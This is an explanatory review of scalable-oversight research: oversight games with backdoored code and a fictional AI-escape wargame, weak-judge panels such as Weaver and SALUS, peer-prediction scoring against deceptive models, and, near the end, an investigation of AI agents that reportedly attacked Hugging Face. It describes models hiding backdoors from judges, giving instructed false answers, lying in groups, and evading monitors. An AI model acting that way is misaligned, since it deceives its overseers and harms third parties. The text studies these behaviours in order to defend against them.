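Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, set up contests between a judge and a model whose aim was to get past it. They took each model's general capability from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, the kind chess players use. If the judge has a rating of J and its opponent a rating of S, the judge's predicted chance of winning is

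1/(1 + 10^((S − J)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a judge rated 400 points lower should win about 9% of the time.

A model's skill at judging can differ from its general capability, so Engels and colleagues also gave each model two ratings for every game, one as judge and one as opponent, based on its results against the other models. They then fitted a line relating these ratings to general capability. The line is flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rises steadily, and flattens again when extra capability brings no further benefit. All three stages appeared in a simple counting game. For the four oversight games, the researchers used a simpler line where the data did not show every stage.

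In the debate game, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge picks a winner without seeing the source text. In Mafia, five players try to identify a hidden opponent through discussion. In the backdoor game, the opponent adds a hidden fault to a program that must still pass its original tests, and the judge inspects the code. In the wargame, a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company, while a third model narrates events and decides the outcome.

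| Game | Judge's skill as capability rises | Opponent's skill as capability rises | Judge's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises steeply | Rises less steeply | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Rises | Roughly flat | 9.4% |

The percentages are predictions from the fitted lines, and they already include the benefit of intermediate judges between the weak judge and the strong system. Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest, but it is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. In the other games, a player making random moves would almost never win.

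The backdoor figure may be too pessimistic. In the games the models played, even the strongest opponents did not significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest judges. The opponents' line is steep because more capable models wrote more backdoors that worked, though their working backdoors were no harder to detect. Once nearly every backdoor works, this improvement runs out and the line should flatten. But the backdoors were simple and often obvious to people, so real ones could be harder to catch.

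The slopes are probably more informative than the percentages. An oversight method has better prospects if the judge gains more from extra capability than its opponent does. Debate had this property on three sets of questions, but on a fourth, neither side's skill changed much with capability.

### Chains of judges

Overseers can divide a wide capability gap into smaller ones. A trusted model judges a slightly stronger model, which then judges a stronger one, and so on up to the system in question. Each step is easier than a single jump, but every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

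Whether this helps depends on how much the game favours the judge. The table below gives the results of Engels and colleagues' formula for a total gap of 800 points, assuming that each extra point of general capability adds one point of skill in the game.

| Judge's chance against an equally capable opponent | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
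| 76% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| 97% | 24% | 58% | 68% | 65% |

In the bottom row, the game gives the judge a 600-point advantage. With four steps, each judge is only 200 points less capable than its opponent, so it wins 91% of the time, and all four judges win 68% of the time. In the top row, the judge has no such advantage, and each extra step only adds another chance to fail. Engels and colleagues proved that a single step is best in that case.

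In the fitted games, the best number of steps grew with the capability gap for debate, Mafia and the wargame, where judges gain more from added capability than their opponents do. For backdoors, two steps were best over a limited range of gaps, and one step was best again at larger gaps. Even with the best number of steps, the judge's chance of success generally fell as the gap widened.

The calculation treats the steps as independent. If one blind spot caused the failures at every step, they would tend to occur together, and the chain would succeed more often than calculated. But a judge that picked up a subtle fault from an earlier step could be worse than its capability implies. The calculation also assumes that a model becomes a trustworthy judge once the previous judge has beaten it. Catching a model's backdoor does not make the model trustworthy, so a developer would still have to retrain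 or replace it before the next step.

### Deferring to the judged model

A judge who accepts everything a system says is right as often as the system is. *Confirmation bias* uses this accuracy as a baseline for human judges. It starts with an influential 2022 study, in which Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could question a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either the people or the chatbot did alone. They credited strategies such as cross-examining the chatbot.

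A simpler explanation is that the person already knows some answers that the model gets wrong. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions and accepts the model's answers to the rest. If the model is equally accurate on both sets of questions, the person scores 20% + 0.8 × 75% = 80%. The person beats the model without examining its arguments, but this advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

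The transcripts fit this explanation. On a test of factual knowledge, participants whose final answer was right had sent 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those whose final answer was wrong, and accuracy was highest when they asked the model nothing. This is not conclusive, since people probably ask more about questions they find hard. The pattern did not appear on a test about long stories, which participants had no time to read in full.

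The researchers then ran two experiments with two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions after talking to GPT-3.5, and half of them also saw the model's arguments for both answers. Those who did not see the arguments were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone (75%). Those who saw them were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model.

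The second experiment gave people more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of the freelancers also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answers. Those with this help scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so accepting all its answers would have been at least as accurate as researching them.

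Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers after the research than before, even when the answers were wrong. Their notes suggest that they took a failure to find contradicting evidence as support. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to point a non-expert towards the right answer.

A judge that only matches this baseline can still be useful, because overall accuracy treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. GPT-4 was wrong on 12 of the 48 questions. Someone who scored 74% could have caught five of those errors while rejecting five or six correct answers. About half of the rejected answers would then be wrong, compared with a quarter of all answers, which would help in deciding what to check again. Participants did move less strongly towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, so their judgments contained some information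 about its errors. For a model that is right 99% of the time, a judge that caught every error but rejected 2% of correct answers would be very useful to an overseer, even though it would score below the baseline.

The baseline matters most when the judge's verdict is final. Several earlier experiments on debate compared it with a single adviser that had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which made deferring to the adviser no better than guessing. *Confirmation bias* reports no published case in which an oversight method with human judges beat a frontier model free to give the answer it believed. Its own experiments tested only simple forms of help, with non-experts and models from 2023.

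### How Weaver combines weak judges

Many weak judges might help where one adds little. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) introduced Weaver, a method for combining them. The panel had 33 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Some were chat models that answered whether a response was correct, and others were reward models trained to give responses a numerical score. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets of exam questions, and the panel had to choose one. On average, at least one of the 100 answers was right for 92% of the questions, so the main difficulty was finding it.

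Weaver first rescales each judge's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If a reward model's scores run from −3 to 9, a score of 6 becomes 0.75. Weaver then turns each score into a vote for or against the answer. The cut-off comes from a labelled sample of about 1% of the questions, or five to ten of them.

Next, it removes judges that approve almost everything or almost nothing. If between 20% and 80% of the answers are right, this means any judge whose approval rate is outside that range. Such judges provide little information and make the other judges' accuracies harder to estimate.

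Weaver estimates how often each remaining judge approves right answers and how often it approves wrong ones. It uses a form of the label-free estimation from agreement covered earlier. Given the share of right answers in the labelled sample, it picks the rates that best reproduce each judge's overall approval rate and each pair's pattern of agreement.

Finally, Weaver converts the votes on each answer into a probability that the answer is right. If a judge approves 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, its approval doubles the odds that an answer is right, and its rejection cuts them to a third. Weaver multiplies these factors across the panel and chooses the answer with the highest probability.

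| How the answer was chosen | Right on average |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Equal weights, ten reward models from the top of a leaderboard | 69.1% |
| Most common of 100 answers | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice | 91.9% |

Weaver's result was slightly above the 86.7% that o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, achieved with one answer per question.

### How much the weights and labels contributed

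With the same 33 judges, weights fitted to the correct answers for all the test questions beat equal weights by up to 11.2 percentage points. An overseer might gain that much if the answers were already known, but when Saad-Falcon and colleagues fitted weights to only 1% of these labels, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average. With so few labels, one common fitting method chose the right answer on competition mathematics 70.5% of the time, worse than taking Llama's first answer (78.0%).

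Weaver avoids most of this loss because it uses the labels only to set the cut-offs and estimate the share of right answers, and gets the weights from agreement between the judges. It beat equal weights by 2.4 to 10.1 points. In one comparison, it averaged 79.0% with a fixed cut-off of 0.5, 84.5% with 1% of the labels and 87.5% with 5%, and more labels didn't improve it further. Removing judges with extreme approval rates helped about as much as the labels did, raising the average from 79.4% to 85.2% and accuracy on graduate-level science from 52.0% to 72.7%.

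The method probably depends on more labels than these figures suggest. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also needed labels before the experiment, to exclude reward models that did no better than chance on the benchmarks' training questions. The best filter varied between benchmarks, so an overseer without labels would not know which to use. On one benchmark, dropping only the judges that approved nearly everything lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 78.4%, while dropping only those that rejected nearly everything raised it to 91.0%.

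The experiment was easier than oversight in two ways. The largest judges were about the same size as the model that wrote the answers, so the capability gap was small. Weaver also had to pick the best of a hundred answers, whereas an engineer reviewing one large code change needs to know whether that change is safe. A panel can rank answers well but still judge poorly whether the top one is good enough.

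The judges also varied unusually widely. The average correlation between two judges' scores was about 0.03. The 0.39 reported for nine leading chat models is a correlation between errors, so the two figures are not comparable. The judges' individual accuracies differed by around 30 points on each benchmark, and weighting can help more when judges differ this much in quality.

### Weaver on room plans and posters

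In their layout experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested Weaver on 26 tasks, half room plans and half posters. GPT-5.4 wrote 50 checking programs for each task. They scored the programs' combined verdicts against a person's verdicts on 100 layouts. The table gives F1 scores for recognising good layouts, where 1 is perfect.

| Judges | Rooms, equal weights | Rooms, Weaver | Posters, equal weights | Posters, Weaver |
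|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking programs | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Models reading a description | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Models looking at a picture | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

With programs as judges, Weaver scored best or tied for best on 18 of the 26 tasks. It helped most with posters, where many programs rejected good layouts and an equal vote gave those programs too much influence. But when four language models were the judges, Weaver never did better than an equal vote and usually did worse. With only four judges, Weaver had little agreement data to learn from, and the models were also bad at the task.

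Replacing the model judges with programs had a larger effect than weighting the judges. A panel of programs with equal votes scored 0.79 on rooms, compared with 0.49 for the better of the two model panels. A program can measure whether two chairs overlap, while a language model has to work it out from a picture or a list of coordinates.

### Weights that change from item to item

One model may be the best judge of some items and a poor judge of others. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) took this into account when auditing benchmarks for database queries. Each item pairs an English question with a reference query written by people, and the reference is sometimes wrong. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each wrote a query for every question. A query that returned a different result from the reference counted as a vote against the reference.

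SALUS begins with 44 rules that compare the queries and their results. It estimates the rules' reliability from their agreement with one another, then selects the 250 references that look most clearly right and the 250 that look most clearly wrong. It uses these as provisional labels to learn when each model is reliable. GPT-4o's reliability, for example, depended mainly on how many tables a query used. On two items, GPT-5 and Claude accepted the reference while GPT-4o and Gemini rejected it. Because one query used two tables and the other three, SALUS accepted one reference and rejected the other, and both decisions were correct.

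Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 298 human-checked references, 166 of which were wrong. The counts below follow from the rates they report.

| Method | Errors caught, of 166 | False alarms, of 132 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALUS | 154 | 15 | 0.919 |
| SALUS, test items kept out of training | 151 | 20 | 0.896 |
| Majority vote of four models | 153 | 25 | 0.890 |
| Best single model (Claude Opus 4.6) | 137 | 15 | 0.862 |

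SALUS caught only one more error than an equal vote but raised ten fewer false alarms. Its lead almost disappeared when the test items were kept out of training, although it still raised fewer false alarms. Under the same restriction, it led more clearly (0.822 to 0.784) on a random sample of 200 items, which represents the benchmark better.

Varying the weights accounts for only a small part of the gain. Zhou and colleagues also tried every fixed rule for turning the four models' votes into a verdict, and used the correct labels to pick the best one. It scored 0.911, about three items short of SALUS. No real overseer could choose a fixed rule that well, but the result suggests that a good fixed rule would come close to SALUS. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) reports better overall results from choosing and weighting judges separately for each item than from fixed panels, but this requires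 more training data and a more complicated training process.

### Measured weights, equal weights and the best single judge

Other recent studies have weighted judges by their measured or estimated reliability, not by the calibration of their numerical ranges as Cooke's method does. The results are mixed.

In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) combined nine small models, with up to 3 billion parameters each, on 1,560 questions. Weights estimated only from agreement among the models did about as well as weights fitted to labels. The weighted panel also beat the best single model, even when that model's answer was chosen by a vote over a matching number of its own samples.

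*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that weighting helped much less with nine larger models. Weighting them by accuracy, or by Dawid and Skene's procedure, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy it would have had with independent errors, even when the weights were calculated from the correct answers. On the second set of sentence-inference questions, the gap was 14 points, so weighting could have added at most about 1.5 points, which would have left the panel well below its best single member. On the first set, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and no choice of positive weights could have corrected the panel's answers to those items.

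Goel and colleagues found that more capable models tend to make more similar errors, which may explain why these results differ. If so, weighting will help least with the most capable judges.

Weighted panels sometimes score better for reasons other than the weights. *Who can we trust?* (2026) compared ways of combining eight judges' opinions of chatbot dialogues. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with people's rankings, averaging the judges equally scored 54.6, and a method that estimated each judge's reliability scored 59.9. A similar ranking method without reliability weights scored 58.5, so the weights added 1.4 points and the better ranking method added the other 3.9.

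More elaborate weighting also needs more labels. A developer could build a table of what usually happens under each combination of verdicts, such as when judges 1 and 4 approve and the rest object. Seven judges giving yes-or-no verdicts produce 128 combinations, so 200 labels would provide fewer than two per combination on average. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, compared such tables with simpler methods, including weighted sums, on four benchmarks with five amounts of labelled data. The simpler methods had lower error in 16 of the 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. Tables had lower error in an artificial task where the answer depended on a particular combination of six judges, but only once there were enough labels. Zhu and colleagues also point out that the same labels have to be used for choosing the judges,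 fitting the weights and checking which version works best.

With few labels, it may also be better to keep weak judges than to drop them. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) simulated panels of 30 judges with an average accuracy of 70%. When the judges were nearly equal, log-odds weights beat the best rule for dropping the weaker ones by 3.2 points, because dropping them discarded useful votes. When the judges differed widely, both approaches were almost perfect, but real panels with shared errors are unlikely to do as well. On real benchmarks, one method of adjusting a panel's stated probabilities needed only about 30 labels to cut the penalty for misplaced confidence roughly tenfold. Two other methods barely improved.

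Most of these studies do not test whether weights learned on one kind of task work on another, because they fit and evaluate the weights on items from the same benchmark. The closest evidence is Saad-Falcon and colleagues' comparison with ten reward models chosen for their high scores on a public leaderboard. Picking answers by those models' average score was only 0.7 points better than taking the first answer, and on competition mathematics it was 2.6 points worse. This tests the choice of judges rather than their exact weights, but it suggests that a good record on general tasks is a poor reason to trust a judge on a specific one.

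### Answer keys and honest mistakes

The experiments on weighted panels could measure success only by using existing answer keys or human ratings. Answer keys can be unreliable. Zhou and colleagues estimate that about 37% of the reference queries in the November 2025 version of BIRD, a widely used database benchmark, are wrong. Weights fitted to a faulty key give extra influence to judges that repeat its mistakes.

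Most of the judged models were also trying to answer correctly. Engels and colleagues did prompt models to mislead a judge, but this may not resemble deception learned in training. Weights based on how well judges catch honest mistakes could even make deception easier. Log-odds weights can let one strong judge outvote several weaker ones, so a system that had learned what the strong judge overlooks could get a flawed change approved over the others' objections.

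## Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

A panel of weak judges works only if its members can tell good answers from bad ones more often than not. Peer prediction tries to avoid this requirement by scoring an answer on how much it helps predict other participants' answers, so nobody has to decide whether the answer is right. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied the idea to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* and found that a very small model could use it to expose deception by a much larger one.

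### Rewarding honesty without an answer key

Peer prediction comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people do best by behaving as the designer wants. Suppose a website pays strangers to review restaurants and can't check what they write. If it pays them for agreeing with each other, they will write whatever they expect most people to write. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed using each review to forecast the next reviewer's report, and paying the review's author according to the forecast's accuracy. A diner who had a bad meal has reason to expect other bad reports, so an honest review gives the best forecast. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) explain in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* that this method requires the website to already know the reviewers' shared prior, meaning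 the probabilities they give to each other's reports before they eat.

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (2004) avoids this problem by asking each person to give an answer and to predict how many people will give each answer. The first part of the score is the logarithm of an answer's actual share divided by its predicted share, so an answer scores well when it is more common than the group predicted. The second part rewards accurate predictions.

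A puzzle from Qiu and colleagues' conference slides shows why this scoring method might favour people who know more. A circle of radius 1 rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it rotate before it returns to its starting point? Many people say 3, but the answer is 4, because the trip around the large circle adds a rotation. Someone who knows this can often predict that others will say 3, while someone who says 3 rarely expects anyone to say 4.

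Suppose 30 people out of 100 answer 4 and predict that 25% will do so, while the other 70 answer 3 and predict that 5% will answer 4. Prelec averages the predictions using the geometric mean, which here is 8.1%. The answer 4 therefore scores ln(0.30/0.081) = 1.31, and by the same calculation the answer 3 scores −0.23. The method selects 4, the correct answer, whereas a majority vote would have chosen 3.

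### Source, target and expert

Qiu and colleagues adapted a later mechanism by Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu, which leaves the predicting to a separate model. In each round, one participant is the source and another is the target. The expert, a third model, predicts the target's answer twice, once without the source's answer and once after reading it. The source earns

log Pr(target's answer given source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

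The score is positive if the source's answer made the target's real answer look more probable. Each participant takes both roles with every other participant, without knowing which role a given answer will serve. The expert can also earn a score for accurate probabilities, but the experiments did not use this score.

The expert reads three earlier questions with answers from two students, Alice and Bob, and then the new question with Alice's answer. A program calculates the probability that the expert gives to the exact text of Bob's answer to the new question. The expert never rates anything, so it needs to be good at predicting text but not at judging it.

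The probabilities in this example are invented. Half of all code changes are safe, and each participant's own verdict is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two honest participants then agree on 68% of changes. Before reading the source's verdict, the expert gives each possible verdict from the target a 50% chance. Afterwards, it gives the one that matches the source's verdict a 68% chance. The source scores ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 when the target agrees and ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.45 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.07. The table compares this average with the results of other behaviour. In the rows where everyone changes strategy, the expert has learned the new pattern.

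| What the participants do | Verdicts that match | Source's average score |
|---|---|---|
| All answer honestly | 68% | 0.07 |
| The source alone always says "safe" | 50% | −0.07 |
| The source alone reverses its verdicts | 32% | −0.21 |
| Everyone always says "safe" | 100% | 0 |
| Everyone reverses their verdicts | 68% | 0.07 |
| Everyone says "safe" if the number of lines is even | 100% | 0.69 |

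### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem in Qiu and colleagues' paper assumes that all participants and experts share one prior, a single set of probabilities for every combination of answers. Under this assumption, honesty by everyone is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning no participant can expect to gain by being the only one to change. The proof uses the fact that an honest source's average score equals the mutual information between its answer and the target's, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. A source can't increase it by distorting its answer or leaving something out.

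Honesty is only one of the equilibria. If everyone always says "safe", a participant that switches to honest answers gains nothing, because its answers can't help predict answers that never change. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) proves that a related mechanism has an equilibrium of this kind, which pays nothing to anyone after the first participant. The theorem therefore also guarantees that no other equilibrium pays any participant more than the honest one. This matters if a group can settle on whichever equilibrium pays best.

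But in the table, a group that reverses all its verdicts gets the same maximum score as an honest group. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that, for a large class of mechanisms that work without knowledge of the prior, truth-telling can never score strictly higher than every agreed relabelling of the answers. A model that starts out mostly honest is unlikely to drift into full reversal, since mixtures of honest and reversed verdicts score lower than either extreme.

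People don't always respond to these incentives as the theory predicts. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants told the truth more often for a fixed payment than for peer-prediction payments. The experimenters had told them the payoffs but not that honesty was an equilibrium.

Qiu and colleagues call the shared prior unrealistic, and their second theorem relaxes it. Each participant and expert now has its own prior, drawn independently from the same population. Two constants limit how far the priors can vary. I₀ bounds how strongly one participant's answer can bear on another's under any one prior, and L₀ bounds how far two priors can disagree about the probability of an answer. With A possible answers, honesty is an approximate equilibrium with probability 1 − δ, meaning that nobody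 can expect to gain more than ε by deviating, if the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + A/δ)

Suppose the two constants add up to 1, there are two possible verdicts, δ is 5%, and ε is 0.05. This ε is only a little below the honest score of 0.07 in the example, so the guarantee would mean almost nothing with a larger one. The formula then requires about 1,300 participants and 1,300 experts. (The proof in the appendix has ε² where the theorem has ε, which would raise the number further.) The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller groups may work, but the theorem provides little information about the handful of models an overseer is likely to have. The theorem also leaves out the claim about maximum payoff.

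In both theorems, honesty means reporting what one believes. A participant with a false belief is honest when it reports that belief.

### Experiments with small experts

The experiments used models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters and 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law. Qiu and colleagues had correct answers to all the questions but used them only to check the results.

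In the training experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then tried to restore its accuracy without labels. Four copies of the original Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, answered each question, and the smallest expert, with 135 million parameters, scored the answers. Training on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy. Pairs chosen by an ordinary judge's ratings worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

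They also measured how well the scores separated honest participants from participants instructed to give convincing false answers. Ordinary judging became worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction became more reliable as the size gap grew, and it still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues explain this with the example of a juror hearing an informant. The less the juror can work out alone, the more they rely on the testimony. An honest informant then helps more and a dishonest one does more damage, which makes them easier to tell apart.

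The 405-billion-parameter model appeared only in a ranking experiment, where larger Llama models tended to score higher than smaller ones. The main deception tests used models with 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters. Most of the deception was also instructed, although the trend reappeared with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

A separate set of comparisons gave less clear-cut results. An honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered each question, and the table gives the share of questions on which the honest copy scored higher.

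| Expert | Two copies of Qwen2.5-7B | Two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80% | 74% |
| SmolLM-360M | 79% | 66% |

With the 7-billion participants, the smaller experts mostly did best, as the main finding predicts. But the 3-billion expert did worse than chance, and with the smaller participants the largest expert did best. The size of the gap is therefore at most a rough guide. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on tasks with known answers and keeping the best one, which again requires labeled tasks that resemble the real work.

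Scores meant to reward honesty also did not reliably identify correct answers. In a test with participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between an answer's peer-prediction score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to rate answers directly gave a correlation of 0.24. Correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, so the differences between these figures matter more than their size. An overseer who had the larger model and wanted to know which answers were correct would have done better to ask it to rate them directly.

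Qiu and colleagues compared average scores with average accuracy by domain. The correlation was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Mathematics was among the method's best subjects, but ground truth in mathematics is often easy to get by other means.

### When the liars are not a minority

An equilibrium protects against one participant who deviates while the others stay honest. The maximum-payoff result also covers groups whose members each transform their own answers, but Qiu and colleagues state that their theorems do not deal with collusion. They ran a first test with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest copies scored higher when one copy lied, but the liars scored higher when two or three did.

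The result was better with an expert of 0.36 billion parameters. Honest copies scored higher than lying ones when one or two of the four lied, and the results were mixed when three did. In all these groups, a copy that switched from honesty to lying lowered its own score on average. So the incentive the theorem describes can hold even when the ranking is unreliable. An overseer who uses the scores as a training reward would care mostly about the incentive, while one choosing between finished answers needs the ranking.

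The deceptive participants each had instructions to give false answers but no way to agree on the same ones, so they were not really colluding. Participants that coordinated would predict each other better, which should raise their scores. The repair of the deceptive Llama was also an easy case, because three of the four participants were honest.

### Errors that copies share

Copies of one model can make the same mistakes without colluding. Suppose the participants in the code example are all honest and each right 80% of the time, but share enough errors to agree on 82% of changes. Their average score rises from 0.07 to 0.22, the same as for independent participants who are right 90% of the time. Like the accuracy estimates based on agreement, the score can't distinguish more accurate participants from those who share more errors. If the participants made all the same errors, they would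 score 0.69, about ten times as much as independent participants of equal accuracy.

This is consistent with the theorems, because the copies are honest and none of them could gain by lying. But it means the score can't be relied on to measure quality, and shared errors are common. Manrique and colleagues found models choosing the same wrong option, and Althoubi found that written reasoning makes a model's wrong answers coincide more often. Simple polling has the same weakness. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, found that polling did not consistently improve accuracy on five benchmarks, even with 25 times the compute of a single answer.

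A correct minority can also lose on a particular question. Suppose the expert gives a 60% chance that the target will answer 3 to the circle puzzle. It raises this to 80% after reading a source that answered 3 and lowers it to 45% after reading one that answered 4. If the target does answer 3, the wrong source scores 0.29 and the right one scores −0.29. Prelec's method avoided this by asking people to predict each other's answers, which participants in Qiu and colleagues' algorithm never do.

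Shared wording may be a bigger problem than shared verdicts. The score covers the whole text of an answer, most of which is reasoning. If two copies write the same ten-word stock phrase, and reading it once raises the expert's probability for each word from 10% to 90%, the phrase alone adds about 22 (10 × ln 9) to the score. A verdict in the code example can add at most 0.69.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether their method merely rewards similarity. They used honest and deceptive versions of models from three families, and smaller experts still did better, so a shared style is unlikely to explain those results. But the test measured whether the scores identified honest participants, and honest models from different families can share a false belief.

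Robertson and Koyejo (2025) use a related score in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*. A model reads two answers and decides whether they respond to the same source, such as a document. The score is the share of real pairs it recognises plus the share of shuffled pairs it recognises, minus one. When the researchers manipulated the answers to fool evaluators, this method stayed above 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while ordinary judges fell to between 0.54 and 0.67. The researchers concede that the method's guarantee can fail if participants add unhelpful overlap to their answers.

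Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown had already proved a general version of this objection in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016). In their example, students grade each other's essays. Judging an essay takes effort, but anyone can see how long it is, and students who all grade by length will agree with one another. A mechanism that uses only the students' reports, without advance information about how the useful signal is distributed, can't distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about length. For any such mechanism, there are situations in which every student prefers that they all grade by length. The last row of the table of invented scores is a similar case, since judging changes by whether they have an even number of lines scores ten times as high as judging them honestly.

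One partial solution is to subtract what the participants are known to share. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) measures how much the answers of two human workers, who may have copied from a chatbot, have in common beyond what a sample from the chatbot would predict. An overseer could use answers from an extra copy of the model in place of the chatbot sample. But one sample doesn't remove all the overlap. On a task of choosing between two responses, two GPT-4 samples still had a shared-information score of 0.26 after the method adjusted for a third, compared with about 0.05 for random reports. The subtraction would also discount correct answers that every copy knows.

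### Training a model on its own agreement

Mytsyk and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy, a model's habit of adopting the user's opinion, with a version of the method in which all the respondents were samples from one model. For each true-or-false question, a user stated a view, and 64 samples from SmolLM3-3B each gave an answer and predicted what percentage of people would say "true". The researchers used Prelec's score as the training reward. After training, the user's view changed the model's answer on 4% of test questions, down from 23%, and accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

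When no user stated a view, accuracy fell by two points, which could easily be chance on 100 test questions. The training had stopped the model from hiding its beliefs but had not corrected them. Qiu and colleagues' results fit this reading, because their training repaired a model taught to deceive but barely changed an ordinary one. Mytsyk and colleagues write that their results "say nothing about correctness" and that the same reward would preserve the errors of a model whose beliefs were wrong.

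The effect was also unreliable. On the true-or-false questions, three of the five models tested hardly changed. Two training runs collapsed, and the model gave the same answer whether or not the user expressed a view. This made it appear completely free of sycophancy. The fault showed only in its accuracy, which fell to about 50%, and measuring accuracy requires labels. Once all 64 samples agree and predict that they will, every sample scores zero, so the reward cannot move the model out of the collapsed state.

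Methods without labels can also recover only the ideas a model already has. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which trains a model on labels it generates itself, includes a task designed to make this method fail, in which a user likes any poem that mentions the sun. The model had no way to guess this preference. Similarly, reviewers of a code change could predict each other well even if none of them knew a company's unwritten rules about who may see which records.

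### Adding a few trusted checks

Gao and colleagues compared two ways to reward participants when trusted evaluators can check only some of the work. Both reward agreement with the trusted evaluator on checked items. On the rest, one uses peer prediction and the other pays a fixed amount. The researchers proved that, under mild conditions, paying a fixed amount never requires more checks than using any peer-prediction mechanism they knew of. A spot check only has to make honesty worthwhile for one participant at a time, whereas peer prediction has to move a whole group away from an arrangement that suits its members.

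The proof assumes that participants treat every item alike, as students might because they can't tell which essays the teacher will mark. But a model might well be able to tell that nobody will check a change of forty thousand lines, and it could then be careless on that change while being careful on short ones.

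## Reports from audits of AI by AI

Researchers can score a judge in an experiment because they already know the correct answers, but no one has those answers after a real incident. The only tool fast enough to search the evidence may also be the kind of system that caused the incident. OpenAI was in this position in July 2026, after hundreds of AI agents it was testing attacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face. It brought in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at OpenAI's offices and is unusually frank about what went wrong when they used AI to investigate AI.

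### Handing the evidence to GPT-5.6 Sol

The evidence included about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and the reasoning it wrote. Many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, one person reading at normal speed would need about 65 working years to read them all. The agents had also sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files.

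The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. These agents, which often managed layers of sub-agents, looked for patterns and picked out a few passages for the investigators to read. OpenAI raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and they used about $400,000 in free credits.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used to analyze the transcripts, also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. Nearly all the others ran on an internal research model from the same developer. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that the analysis agents were "similarly capable" to the agents in the incident.

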